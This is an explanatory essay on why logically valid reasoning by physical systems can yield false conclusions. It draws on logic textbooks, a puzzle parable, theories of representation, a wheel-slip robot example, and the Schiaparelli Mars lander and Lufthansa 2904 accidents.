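# Why Valid Reasoning Can Reach False Conclusions in a Physical System

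## What a valid inference guarantees and what it leaves open

In logic, an inference is valid when its conclusion is true in every case in which all its premises are true. Validity doesn't guarantee that the premises are true, so a reasoner can make no logical mistake and still arrive at a false belief about the world. This matters in practice because every actual reasoner, whether a person, a spacecraft computer or an AI model, is a physical system. It reasons from internal states, such as memories, sensor readings and learned parameters, that only partly match the reasoner's surroundings. Researchers in logic, philosophy of mind, engineering and AI safety study how such a reasoner can go wrong without breaking any rule, and how it could notice.

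### Arguments, validity and soundness

In logic, an argument is a collection of premises together with a conclusion. *forall x* (Magnus, Button and colleagues, 2021), an open textbook of formal logic, defines an argument as valid if no case makes all the premises true and the conclusion untrue. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true, so the conclusion of a sound argument is always true.

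*Wrong Premises*, part of an online logic text from the University of Texas, has an everyday example, which runs roughly as follows:

- If it is raining, the pavement is wet.
- It is raining.
- Therefore the pavement is wet.

On a rainy day in an open street, the premises "If it is raining, the pavement is wet" and "It is raining" are both true, and the argument that the pavement is wet is sound. If the first premise is instead "If it is raining, the pavement is dry", the same rule (from "if P then Q" and P, infer Q) leads to the false conclusion that the pavement is dry. The second argument is as valid as the first, so someone who checked only the reasoning would find no error in either.

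Validity is a property of a reasoning step, and one can judge it without deciding whether the step's premises or conclusion are true. In *Validity* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, distinguishes whether each local step was correct from whether the reasoner reached the correct conclusion.

Most everyday reasoning does not meet this standard, but it is often still good reasoning. Magnus and colleagues give an example of a good argument that is not valid: it has snowed in Calgary every winter so far, so it will snow there this winter. The conclusion could be false, since this winter could be the first without snow. Nobody is surprised when an argument of this kind reaches a false conclusion. It is more puzzling when a valid argument does, because the reasoner seems to have left no room for error.

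The definition also leaves open what counts as a case. Suppose a spaceship took six hours to get from a space station to Jupiter, and someone concludes that the distance was less than 14 billion kilometres. If the only cases are those that the laws of physics permit, the argument is valid, because covering that distance or more in six hours would require travelling faster than light. If cases can include faster-than-light travel, the argument is invalid unless "nothing travels faster than light" is added as a premise. Both versions rely on the same assumption, but in the first it is built into the choice of cases, so someone who checks the premises one by one will not find it.

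### Interpretation, and what a false conclusion shows

Symbols are true or false only once someone has given them an interpretation, which specifies the things and properties they stand for. The modern definition of validity takes "every case" to mean every interpretation, so an argument is valid if every interpretation that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Words such as "all", "not" and "if" keep their meaning in every interpretation, while the other words may stand for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces this definition to a 1936 paper by the logician Alfred Tarski.

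This is why form is enough to establish validity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the form "All A are B; no B are C; therefore no A are C". If A means tigers, B mammals and C creatures with feathers, the premises and conclusion are all true. If A means spider monkeys, B elephants and C animals, they are all false. Someone who sees only the letters cannot tell which reading is intended.

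These definitions imply that if a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false under the interpretation in use. If all the premises were true, validity would make the conclusion true as well. A person who steps outside and finds the pavement dry has learned that it is not raining, or that rain does not wet this pavement (there may be an awning over it). The argument does not show which premise is false. The philosopher James Pryor notes in *Vocabulary Describing Arguments* that anyone who rejects a conclusion is committed to finding either a bad step or a false premise. A valid argument has no bad step, so a premise must be false.

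Whether a premise is true depends on the interpretation in use. Suppose R in a note stands for rain in this street today. If a reader takes R to mean rain in another town, or yesterday's rain, a premise that was true when written may be false as the reader uses it, even though every symbol is unchanged. The interpretation must also stay fixed from the first premise to the conclusion. If R means rain in one town in one premise and rain in another town in the next, the argument only looks valid.

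In a valid inference, a true conclusion can lend the premises some support, but it does not prove that all of them are true. Suppose someone indoors hears water against the window, concludes that it is raining and infers that the pavement is wet. The pavement is wet, but the water came from a neighbour's hose. The inference was valid and its conclusion true, even though the premise was false. An observer who checked only the conclusion would count this as a success. The false belief about rain would remain, and could later lead the person to another conclusion that is false, such as that the reservoir is filling.

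### The jester and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's short story *The Parable of the Dagger* (2008) shows a valid derivation contradicted by a physical fact. A court jester gives a king two boxes, one containing gold and the other an angry frog. Each box has a complicated inscription about frogs, gold and which inscription is false, and the jester tells the king that exactly one inscription is true. The king opens the wrong box, and the frog attacks him.

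The king lost fairly. There are four combinations of where the frog is and which inscription is true. Several readers checked each one in the comments. Only two are consistent, and both put the frog in the first box. The solution is reliable because of the jester's spoken promise. If the frog had been in the second box, no assignment of truth to the inscriptions would have fitted what he said, and he would have been lying.

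The next day the king has the jester brought in chains and shows him two more boxes. One holds the key to the chains, the king tells him, and the other a dagger for his heart. The first box bears the words "Either both inscriptions are true, or both inscriptions are false." On the second is written "This box contains the key." Call the inscriptions A and B. With its assumptions written out, the jester's reasoning is this:

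1. A is either true or false.
2. A is true exactly when A and B are both true or both false.
3. Suppose A is true. Then by line 2 the inscriptions agree, so B is true.
4. Suppose A is false. Then by line 2 the inscriptions differ, and since A is false, B is true.
5. By line 1 one of these suppositions holds, so B is true.
6. B is true exactly when the key is in the second box. So the key is in the second box.

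He opens the second box and finds the dagger. As the guards drag him off, he protests that this is logically impossible. The king replies that he wrote the inscriptions and then put the dagger where he liked.

Each step in the derivation is valid. Line 2 has the form "A if and only if (A if and only if B)", and a truth table confirms what the jester took from it:

| A | B | A and B agree | Line 2 holds |
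|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | yes |
| true | false | no | no |
| false | true | no | yes |
| false | false | yes | no |

Line 2 holds in exactly the rows where B is true, so anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 must also accept B. But the dagger was in the second box, so B was false. Since the reasoning was valid, something the jester took for granted was also false.

The problem is with A, not line 6. B is true or false depending on whether the second box contains the key. But if B is false, line 2 makes A true exactly when A is false, so A can't consistently be either. Nor can the jester merely have overlooked the possibility that both inscriptions were false, as some readers suggested, because two false inscriptions would agree, which would make A true.

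Lines 1 and 2 are therefore substantive assumptions here, though they look like harmless remarks about what it is for a sentence to be true. A can have a consistent truth value only if B is true, meaning that the key is in the second box. By assuming that the inscriptions must be consistently true or false of the contents, the jester had assumed something as strong as his conclusion. One reader pointed out that the same trick proves anything. If an inscription reads "either this inscription is true and the Earth is flat, or it is false and the Earth is not flat", and we grant that it is true or false, the same steps lead to the conclusion that the Earth is flat.

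The jester assumed that the inscriptions were either true or false, though no one had told him so. The story adapts a puzzle from Smullyan's *What is the Name of This Book* (1978), in which Portia asks her suitor to find a portrait in one of two caskets, and then to avoid a dagger in one of three. The suitor reasons much as the jester does and fails both times. Smullyan explains the error in two ways. Without any information about whether the sentences are true, he writes, the caskets could carry any sentences at all and the object could be in any of them. Alternatively, the suitor was wrong to assume that each sentence was either true or false.

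In the comments on the parable, readers argued at length over whether the jester's mistake was to assume a connection between the inscriptions and the boxes' contents, or to assume only that the inscriptions were either true or false and deduce the connection from that. For these two boxes the dispute makes little difference, because the second assumption implies the first.

Smullyan's contrast with an earlier puzzle in the same chapter is more useful. In that puzzle, one casket reads "Exactly one of these two caskets was fashioned by Bellini", and an earlier Portia has told her suitor that Bellini put only true inscriptions on his caskets and his rival Cellini put only false ones on his. The inscription is about who made the two caskets, so their history makes it true or false. If the suitor had reasoned validly and the portrait had still turned up in the other casket, he should have concluded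 that Portia lied. The later Portia, like the king, promised only that the object was in one of the containers, which was true.

Textbook logic routinely makes the jester's assumption. Magnus and colleagues state that every case they consider makes each sentence true or false and never both, and that some philosophers of logic dispute this. So one could say that the jester had a false premise, or that he applied a system of logic to sentences it does not cover. Either way, the error was in his starting assumptions. Whether such failures always come from a false premise is a separate question.

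### Was the jester unreasonable?

Several readers of *The Parable of the Dagger* took the jester's side. The king had copied the form of the jester's own game, and in games of that form the inscriptions are clues. One reader wrote that the jester got the right answer by the normal rules of such puzzles, and that the king set him up to fail. Another argued from the same convention that the jester should have been suspicious when the king didn't say how many inscriptions were true. The jester had said this aloud in the first game, where he vouched only for his spoken words.

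The objection has force, but it affects only how we should judge the jester, not where the dagger is. It treats his hidden premise as an ordinary empirical belief that people who present boxes with inscriptions intend the inscriptions to be informative. Such a belief can be well supported and still be false in a particular case, so the jester should assign it a probability. Suppose he gives probability *p* to the king's having followed the convention, and thinks that otherwise the key is equally likely to be in either box. Then the second box holds the key with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, which is 0.9 if *p* is 0.8. If he thinks instead that the king would break the convention only to trap him, the probability is *p*. Because the king has recently encountered the frog, *p* may well be under one half, in which case the first box is the better choice.

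The jester could not justify the word "impossible". A reader of a companion piece, *The Parable of Hemlock*, pointed out that certainty about the conclusion of a valid argument depends entirely on certainty about its premises. The jester had checked his steps and found them certain, but he was wrong to treat the conclusion as equally certain.

### Premises as states of matter

A physical reasoner's premises are states of matter produced by something such as a sensor, a course of training or a designer, whereas a textbook's premises are simply given. The jester's premises presumably came from a career spent on puzzles whose inscriptions could be trusted to make sense. The rules of inference operate on these physical states whether or not the premises are true. John Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) describes formal systems as games in which each move relocates, alters,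 adds or removes a token. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* applies the idea to computers, where the tokens are data structures spread across memory.

A rule in such a game applies to a token because of its kind, regardless of how the token got there. Suppose that a weather station's memory contains the token for "it is raining". Rain on the sensor may have put it there, or a spilled cup of coffee, or a programmer who chose it as the default value. In each case the program infers by the same valid step that the pavement is wet. Logic as a discipline does not address whether the token is there because of rain. In a passage that Downes quotes in *Notes on Brian Cantwell Smith, Rehabilitating Representation*, Smith, a philosopher of computing, observes that nothing in the logicist framework requires an account of what ties the symbols to the things they stand for.

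*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on how AI systems could trust their own reasoning and one another's, illustrates the point with chess. A program that was never given the castling rule will draw wrong conclusions about any position where castling matters, and more careful reasoning will neither correct them nor reveal the omission. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that a chess robot's program does not explicitly contain the assumption that its rules are correct, and does not use any such assumption to choose a move. Readers contested the essay's larger claims about self-trust, but the chess example does not depend on them.

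Adding the missing assumption, "My other premises are correct," would not help much, because it would be one more state in memory, with its own history, and the rules would handle it like any other. Yudkowsky also argues in *The Parable of Hemlock* (2008) that a valid syllogism is valid in every possible world, so observing its validity gives no information about which world one is in. "All humans are mortal; Socrates is human; therefore Socrates is mortal" is just as valid in a world where hemlock is harmless or Socrates never lived.

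Checking premises requires evidence that comes from the things they describe and does not depend on the premises themselves. One reader of *The Parable of the Dagger* suggested that the jester could have rattled the boxes before he opened one. The sound would have been weak evidence, but the contents would have caused it, whereas the king could have written the same inscriptions whatever he put inside.

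## How internal states correspond to the world

A physical reasoner uses internal states to represent the world, and it reasons in three steps. Encoding turns a situation into an internal state, by sensing or by description. Inference turns that state into another one by rule. Decoding turns the result into an action or a claim about the situation. Logical validity concerns only inference. Whether the final claim is true also depends on correspondence, the match between internal states and the world that lets results about the states hold for the world.

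### Images and working models

The physicist Heinrich Hertz stated what this match requires in *The Principles of Mechanics* (1894). He wrote that we form images of external objects in such a way that whatever follows from the image in thought is an image of what follows from the object in nature. For example, a physicist represents a dropped stone by two numbers, one for its height and one for its speed, and calculates two new numbers for half a second later. The image meets Hertz's requirement if the new numbers represent the stone's actual height and speed at that time.

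Two numbers do not resemble a stone, and Hertz did not think they had to. Hüttemann's *Pluralism and the Hypothetical in Heinrich Hertz's Philosophy of Science* quotes him as writing that images need not agree with things in any other respect, and that we have no means of knowing whether they do. Hertz's teacher, Hermann von Helmholtz, had already treated sensations as signs that need not resemble their causes. Schiemann's *The Loss of World in the Image* describes how Helmholtz came to allow one further match, in the timing of events, which can follow one another and recur regularly in our sensations just as they do outside us.

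Hertz gave an example in his 1884 lectures. He said physicists may not be entitled to speak literally of an atom's diameter, but what they call the diameter for a particular gas is still a length that connects the gas's heat conductivity, internal friction, dielectric constant and refraction of light. If those relations hold, calculations using that length will be correct whether or not atoms are little balls.

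More than one image can have the right consequences. From this, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann inferred that science cannot aim at a single correct theory. Hüttemann argues that Hertz himself disagreed and expected experiments to rule out all but one image. In either case, successful predictions show only that an image has had the right consequences so far, not that it is right.

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) divided the same cycle into translation, reasoning and "retranslation", and he found it in machines as well as people. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, uses pulleys on levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. Craik said the machine has a similar relation-structure to the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter to its user,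 even though it looks nothing like the sea. He suggested that brains do this too. In his account, sense organs excite patterns in the nervous system, the patterns interact, and the result drives the muscles.

In Craik's account, reasoning is a physical process that runs alongside the one it predicts. He wrote that any working model is "bound somewhere to break down" because it is a different thing from what it models. It may have extra properties or be missing some of the original's. Kelvin's tide-predicting machine, for example, has no part that corresponds to the wind, so a gale can push the sea well above the height it predicts.

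### The diagram and its condition

In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) drew this cycle as a diagram. They wanted to settle whether unconventional devices such as soap films and slime moulds compute, and they started from how physicists test a theory. Let p be a physical state and H the physical change it undergoes, so that H(p) is the state afterwards. The representation R assigns an internal state to a physical one, and C is the internal computation.

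```
                    C  (inference)
     R(p)  ------------------------->  C(R(p))  ≈  R(H(p))
      ^                                               ^
      |  R  (encoding)                                |  R
      |                                               |
      p    --------------------------------------->  H(p)
                    H  (physical change)
```

Two routes lead from the bottom left to the top right. A reasoner can represent the present state and calculate, which gives C(R(p)). Or it can let the world take its course and represent the outcome, which gives R(H(p)). Hertz's requirement is that both routes arrive at the same place. Measurements and models are never perfect, so Horsman and colleagues ask only that the two results be close enough for the purpose. A student repeating a well-known measurement can accept a larger gap than a team searching for the Higgs boson.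 If d is the distance between two internal states and e is the tolerance, the condition is

d(R(H(p)), C(R(p))) ≤ e

Fletcher (2018), in *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, writes the condition in almost this form and calls a theory "ε-valid" where it holds. The domain of validity is the set of states p that satisfy the condition. Increasing the tolerance never removes states from this set.

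This sense of "valid" differs from the logician's, because the condition involves H, which is whatever the world actually does. (Smith's complaint about logic, that it gives no account of what ties symbols to things, applies to proofs about programs for the same reason.)

Once people trust that the two routes agree, they can calculate an outcome instead of waiting for it. They then have to decode the result, which involves further choices. *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation* (Horsman, Kendon and Stepney, 2018) describes seven guests who use a calculator to split a restaurant bill of £93.47. The answer is 13.352857..., which the guests read as pounds and round up to £13.36 because nobody can pay a fraction of a penny. If they had rounded to the nearest penny, they would have paid £13.35 each and left the bill 2p short, even though the division was correct.

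When a computer carries out the inference, the hardware has to match a model, and the model has to match the world. Someone represents the system of interest as a model, then sets up the computer so that its physical states stand for the model's states. Horsman and colleagues emphasise that the computer simulates only the model, never the system itself. The hardware can fail to match the model, as in the Intel Pentium chip whose faulty design gave wrong results for some arithmetic. The hardware can also work perfectly while the model fails to match the world.

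Comparing a prediction with an outcome can also go wrong, because the comparison relies on R to describe the outcome. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. A cable was not connected as the physicists expected, so the detections had the wrong time stamps. This error in the physicists' account of their apparatus made relativity appear to have failed.

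A critic can object that R is too easy to find. Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, warn that the scheme may share a problem with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's older account, on which a system computes whatever its states can be mapped onto. With enough freedom in the mapping, a rock computes everything. Horsman and colleagues had already replied to objections of this kind that a representation chosen after the event predicts nothing. Their 2018 chapter compares a stopped clock with a slow one. You can get the right time from a stopped clock only by consulting a second clock, which supplies all the information, whereas a clock known to be five minutes slow needs only a fixed correction.

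That reply doesn't settle every dispute about what counts as a computer, but it is good enough for a reasoner that has to act. A reasoner that could reinterpret its internal states after each outcome would never be wrong, but it would never have predicted anything either. Horsman and colleagues require only that something physical uses the representation. The user need not be a person, and they consider even a bacterium steering towards food a possible case.

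### A robot with slipping wheels

*A Primer on Odometry and Motor Control* (Olson, 2004) defines odometry as "using knowledge of your wheel's motion to estimate your vehicle's motion". Suppose a robot sets off down a straight corridor from a known point. Its wheels measure 0.5 m around, so its program multiplies the number of turns by 0.5 to get the distance in metres. But the wheels slip by 2 percent on this floor, so each turn moves the robot only 0.49 m.

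To fit this to the diagram, let R assign to the robot its true distance from the starting point, H be a drive of n turns, and C the program's arithmetic. The distance at the start is zero. Then

- C(R(p)) = 0.5n
- R(H(p)) = 0.49n
- the gap between them is 0.01n.

When the computed distance equals the distance to a certain door, the robot stops and concludes "I am in front of the door". If the doorway is wide enough that this is true anywhere within 0.45 m of its centre, the conclusion is true as long as the error, 0.01n m, is at most 0.45 m. That allows up to 45 turns, or a computed distance of 22.5 m.

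If the door is 20 m away, the robot stops after 40 turns, having gone 19.6 m, and is in front of the door. If the door is 25 m away, it stops after 50 turns, having gone 24.5 m, and is facing the wall. The multiplication is correct both times. Nothing inside the robot, including its memory, marks 22.5 m as the distance beyond which it misses the door. The premise that a turn covers 0.5 m was wrong by a centimetre from the first turn, yet it led to a true conclusion about every door in the first 22 m of the corridor.

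Whether the robot's conclusion holds depends on both the floor and the distance traveled. With 1 percent slip, the robot can go 45 m before the conclusion fails, and with 5 percent, only 9 m. The limit also depends on the conclusion itself. In the table, slip stays at 2 percent and the conclusion varies.

| Conclusion | Room for error | Holds up to a computed distance of |
|---|---|---|
| My charging plug is lined up with the socket | 1 cm | 0.5 m |
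| I am in front of the door | 45 cm | 22.5 m |
| I am in the east wing | 5 m | 250 m |
| The second door is farther away than the first | any difference will do | no limit, if the slip is the same on both drives |

The last row needs no tolerance because constant slip stretches every computed distance by the same factor. Every distance the robot computes is wrong, but however far it drives, it still gets the order of the distances and their ratios right, such as one door being twice as far away as another. Whether its internal map is accurate, and over what domain, therefore depends on which kind of claim we are checking.

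The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* shows the same dependence. Nakagaki and colleagues filled a maze about 4 cm across with the mould and put food at the entrance and the exit. Over some hours the mould withdrew from the dead ends and, in most trials, shrank to a single route. Horsman and colleagues review the results of 19 trials. At one place in the maze, two alternative routes differed in length by 20 percent, and whenever the mould settled on one of them, it was the shorter. At another place the routes differed by 2 percent, and the mould settled on the shorter one five times and the longer one six times, no better than chance. The mould is therefore a reliable guide to which route is shorter only in the first case, although either result gives a way through the maze. Two of the trials produced no path, and nobody had shown that the method works in larger mazes.

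Horsman and colleagues observe that when the gap is too large, a scientist changes the theory, while an engineer changes the product to meet its specification. Either would work for the robot. Its owner could measure the slip and replace 0.5 with 0.49 in the program, or fit tyres that grip. The owner could also change nothing and settle for the weaker conclusion "I am within a metre of the door", which holds for 50 m.

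The corrected program also works only while the slip stays close to 2 percent. If someone mops the floor and the slip rises to 3 percent, each turn covers 0.485 m instead of the 0.49 m the program now assumes, and the conclusion about the door fails after about 44 m.

The domain of validity depends on the robot and the floor, whether or not anyone has measured it, and tests give only partial information about it. Horsman and colleagues point out that any later use of a theory falls outside its tests, if only because it happens at a different time. An engineer might try the robot on a dozen doors, none more than 15 m away, and find that it stops at the right door every time. A record of only these successes gives no hint of trouble at 25 m. But if the engineer also measures where the robot stops and finds it 10 cm short at 5 m, 20 cm at 10 m and 30 cm at 15 m, the limit is easy to work out.

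That calculation assumes that the error will keep growing in proportion to distance, and wheel slip is a reason to expect this. People who know a device only from its recorded inputs and outputs have no such reason. Horsman and colleagues give the example of a liquid crystal display that an automatic search had configured to compute. Its users could rely on it under the conditions they had tried, but they had no way to predict how it would behave under others.

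### Whether imperfect representation guarantees error

The robot ran into trouble because its program left out one factor. *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993), a paper on how AI programs store what they know, argues that every reasoner must run into trouble of this kind. It describes a representation as a surrogate, which stands in for the thing itself. A program that plans the assembly of a bicycle, for example, has to reason about wheels and chains that are not inside it.

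They argue that no surrogate for a natural object has perfect fidelity, because anything other than the thing itself differs from it, if only in location. (They make an exception for mathematical objects, which a machine can capture exactly.) Every description of the natural world therefore omits some of its complexity, and may also introduce artefacts, which are features the world doesn't have. So the reasoner's model of the world is wrong somewhere, and some conclusions from it will be false, however carefully the reasoner draws them. They write of any entity that reasons about the natural world that "if it reasons long enough and broadly enough, it is guaranteed to err." They add that neither sound inference (roughly what logicians call valid inference) nor a better representation can prevent this.

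The step from "incomplete" to "wrong" is the weak point, because leaving something out is not the same as asserting something false. Davis and colleagues say that in describing the world we must "lie, by omission at least". But the robot, which has no internal state for the colour of the doors, holds no false belief about their colour, and the omission does not affect its conclusions about distance. More generally, if every statement in a reasoner's memory is true, valid inference from those statements yields only true conclusions, however much the memory leaves out.

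Slip caused an error because the program's rule, "distance equals turns times 0.5", implies that only the number of turns affects the distance. The rule "distance is at most turns times 0.5" also omits slip, but it stays true on any floor where the wheels spin without the robot sliding forward. An omission leads to a false conclusion only if the omitted factor affects the thing inferred and the reasoner infers as though it did not.

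In the diagram, suppose that R assigns the same internal state to two physical states p and q, so that R(p) = R(q). Then C must give the same answer for both. If the outcomes R(H(p)) and R(H(q)) are also the same, a suitable C can be right every time. If the outcomes are more than 2e apart, no single answer can lie within e of both, so C is wrong in at least one of the two cases, whatever its rules are. Craik had already warned that a symbol is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct types of thing.

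Suppose the robot works in two corridors that look identical to it, one with no slip and one with 2 percent. After n wheel turns, its true positions in the two corridors differ by 0.01n m. The safest single answer is halfway between them, 0.495n m, which stays within 0.45 m of both until the 90th turn, at about 45 m. After that, no rule for converting wheel counts into a single position can be right in both corridors, so better logic won't help. The robot needs an internal state that differs between the two corridors, perhaps from a sensor that detects wet ground, or it has to give a range instead of a single position.

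"Between 0.49n and 0.5n metres" is true in both corridors at any distance, though it still assumes that the slip never exceeds 2 percent. It is also less useful, because at long distances the range is too wide for the robot to determine whether it has reached the door.

Digital computers show how much a representation can safely omit. A chip treats any voltage in a high band as 1 and any in a low band as 0, whatever its exact value. As Horsman and colleagues explain, designers leave a gap between the bands so that small physical errors either don't change the digit or can be found and corrected. The representation discards all the differences between voltages within a band, yet the arithmetic comes out exactly right. Davis and colleagues concede that a good choice of representation may minimise or even eliminate error for a specific task.

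Artefacts are more dangerous than omissions because they make part of a representation false. Physicists usually treat matter as continuous and describe it with real numbers. The Banach–Tarski theorem states that a solid ball can be divided into a finite number of pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the first. The proof is valid, but nobody can double a ball of gold this way, because gold consists of atoms and the proof relies on properties of the real numbers that no collection of atoms has. Horsman and colleagues use the theorem to warn against assuming that whatever is possible in a model is also possible in the thing it models. Treating the gold as continuous is harmless for most purposes, such as finding the ball's weight.

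The argument of Davis and colleagues therefore holds in a weaker form. A physical reasoner has a limited number of internal states and the world has vastly more, so many different situations must share a state. This leads to error if the situations differ in a way that matters to a question the reasoner takes up, the reasoner gives a definite answer, and it meets a situation for which that answer is wrong. A robot that only compares distances on the same floor may never meet such a situation. A reasoner that takes up more kinds of questions is more likely to err, because each new kind may depend on differences that its internal states omit. If it answers all sorts of questions about an open environment and never declines, it is almost certain to err in practice, but its imperfect representations do not by themselves guarantee error.

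Davis and colleagues point out that valid inference ensures only that the reasoning itself introduces no error. They conclude that when a representation already contains errors, an invalid shortcut adds one more source of error, which the reasoner should weigh against what the shortcut gains. For example, if the robot rounds its final distance to the nearest 10 cm, that invalid step can add up to 5 cm of error, while wheel slip has already caused 40 cm of error after 20 m of travel.

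## Machines that calculated correctly from wrong internal states

Calculating correctly from a wrong internal state does little harm when it only makes a robot stop in front of a wall, but in spacecraft and aircraft it has destroyed missions and contributed to deaths. Investigators have reconstructed some of these failures in enough detail that one can write each as an argument, with the premises stored in the machine, the rule it applied and the conclusion it acted on, and identify the false premise.

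### The Schiaparelli landing

The European Space Agency built the Schiaparelli module to practise landing on Mars before a later rover mission. The module crashed there on 19 October 2016. In *ExoMars 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), who chaired the inquiry, traced the crash to violent swinging just after the parachute opened.

During its descent, Schiaparelli had no sensor that directly measured its attitude, meaning its orientation in space. An inertial measurement unit measured how fast the module was turning, and the guidance software added up the turns to estimate the attitude. As in odometry, which adds up distances, an error that enters the total stays there.

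The parachute opened about three minutes after the module entered the atmosphere. As the parachute filled, the module swung back and forth about two and a half times a second, and for a moment it turned faster than the unit could measure. The unit set a flag to show that it had reached its limit, a condition called saturation. While the flag was set, the software treated the module as turning steadily at the limiting rate. But the module was still swinging, so its turns in one direction soon cancelled those in the other. When the flag cleared, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, equivalent to a module hanging almost upside down.

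The error was this large because the flag stayed set for too long. Suppose the limit was 150 degrees a second. Adding up that rate for 1.1 seconds gives 165 degrees. The engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, which would have added only about 2 degrees. Nobody had measured how long the flag actually lasted when ESA's contractor accepted the unit.

The sensor worked. In tests after the crash, units of the same kind performed normally under high angular acceleration. The module's accelerometers, which sat away from its centre of gravity and so also registered rotation, agreed with the gyroscopes. The flag correctly indicated that the rate had exceeded the limit. The error came from treating the flag as a sign of a steady rate equal to the limit.

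The swinging soon died down, and the module descended normally, tilting by less than 3 degrees. Forty seconds after the parachute opened, the module dropped its front heat shield, and shortly afterwards it switched on a radar that measured the distance to the ground. The radar measured along its own line of sight, so the software had to correct for tilt. If *r* is the measured distance and θ the angle between the line of sight and straight down, the altitude over level ground is

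*h* = *r* cos θ

The table applies this formula to a distance of 4,000 m, which is an illustrative figure and not a reading from the flight.

| Tilt used in the calculation | Cosine | Calculated altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 4,000 m |
| 3° | 0.9986 | 3,995 m |
| 60° | 0.5 | 2,000 m |
| 165° | −0.966 | −3,864 m |

A tilt error of a few degrees hardly matters here, but beyond 90 degrees the cosine is negative and the result lies underground. With the illustrative distance, the software's argument ran as follows:

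1. While the flag was set, the module was turning at the limiting rate.
2. The angle turned is the rate multiplied by the time, so the module is now tilted by about 165 degrees.
3. The ground is 4,000 m away along the radar's line of sight.
4. Altitude is distance times the cosine of the tilt, so the altitude is −3,864 m.
5. The parachute is to go once the altitude is below a set limit. It is below the limit, so release the parachute.

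Line 1 is false. The formulas in lines 2 and 4 are correct, the radar reading in line 3 was accurate, and line 5 is a sensible rule for a lander with an accurate altitude estimate. Schiaparelli released its parachute and started its thrusters.

The software was to stop the thrusters when the module's energy, which it calculated from altitude and vertical speed, fell below a threshold. Per kilogram, this energy is *gh* + *v*²/2, where *g* is 3.71 m/s² on Mars. At the illustrative altitude of −3,864 m, the first term is about −14,300 joules. Even at 150 m/s, the module's speed when it hit the ground, the second term is only 11,250 joules, so the total is negative. The software switched the thrusters off as soon as its rules allowed, after 3 seconds. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds.

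Schiaparelli was then about 3.7 km above the surface. It fell for 34 seconds, switching on the systems meant for use after landing as it fell. Every later step followed from the negative altitude estimate. Tolker-Nielsen reports that ESA's software specialists found that the software "performed as expected", even reproducing a sign error in its specification that did not affect the outcome.

### The consistency check

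The software had detected a problem. Once the radar was on, the software checked the changes in altitude and velocity derived from the radar against those derived from the inertial unit. This check failed for more than five seconds, but the software used the radar anyway because its designers had reasoned that landing was impossible without it.

That reasoning was correct as far as it went, and so was the radar. The designers had planned for only one explanation of a disagreement, a radar fault, and had treated the attitude estimate as perfect. The software could therefore wait for the radar or go ahead with it, but it had no procedure for doubting the attitude. Accepting the radar meant multiplying a good distance by the cosine of a bad angle. (Rejecting a radar can be just as disastrous, as it was for the lunar lander Hakuto-R in 2023.)

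Data on board were enough to show that the attitude estimate was wrong. If the module had really been almost upside down, its radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echoes from the ground. But the software had no rule connecting radar echoes with the module's attitude, so the two incompatible states remained in memory. It also had no rule that an altitude above the surface can't be negative, or that a module can't drop from 3.7 km to below ground in a second. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checks of both kinds. The inquiry board believed the module might still have landed if the software had used the radar to work out its tilt, though this would have required deciding which of two conflicting premises to reject.

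The designers also started from a false premise, that the module would swing much more gently under its parachute than it did. Their parachute model left out the way the open area pulses at supersonic speed. One of their simulations had produced a swing rate above 150 degrees a second, but they didn't study the worst combinations of conditions around that case. Because they expected the module to stay within the sensor's range, they didn't guard against saturation. Later simulations by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, using a more detailed parachute model, exceeded the limit in a substantial number of runs.

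### When an aircraft counts as on the ground

Unlike Schiaparelli's software, which held a wrong number, the computers on Lufthansa flight 2904 had accurate readings but applied a definition of "on the ground" that did not fit the landing. The Airbus A320 arrived at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993, with 70 people on board. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) records what followed second by second.

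An A320 slows down with the help of ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both can be dangerous in flight, so the computers kept them locked until the aircraft passed a test. The spoilers needed one of two conditions:

- the struts of both main landing gears were compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg; or
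- the wheels on both main landing gears were turning faster than 72 knots.

The reversers needed the first condition. The crew could not override the lock.

The pilots were flying about 20 knots faster than usual because of a warning about sudden changes in the wind, and they had a strong tailwind. They banked to the right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. The nose wheel followed three seconds later. The wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, however, and the left strut did not compress far enough until nine seconds after the first touch, when the aircraft was 1,525 m along the runway. The wheels cannot have met the speed condition before then either, since that would have released the spoilers.

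The computers' logic was that an aircraft on the ground meets at least one of the conditions, and this aircraft met neither, so it was not on the ground. The second premise was true and the inference was valid, but the first premise was false for an aircraft rolling on its right wheels and nose wheel. The definition also made the problem worse. Spoilers help put weight on the wheels, but the computers did not deploy them because there was too little weight on the wheels.

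The pilots made the opposite mistake. Because the right main gear had touched down, they thought both main gears were down, and they tried to brake when they could still have taken off again. The wheel brakes depended on a separate wheel-speed condition and started to work about four seconds after the spoilers unlocked. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and one pilot and one passenger died.

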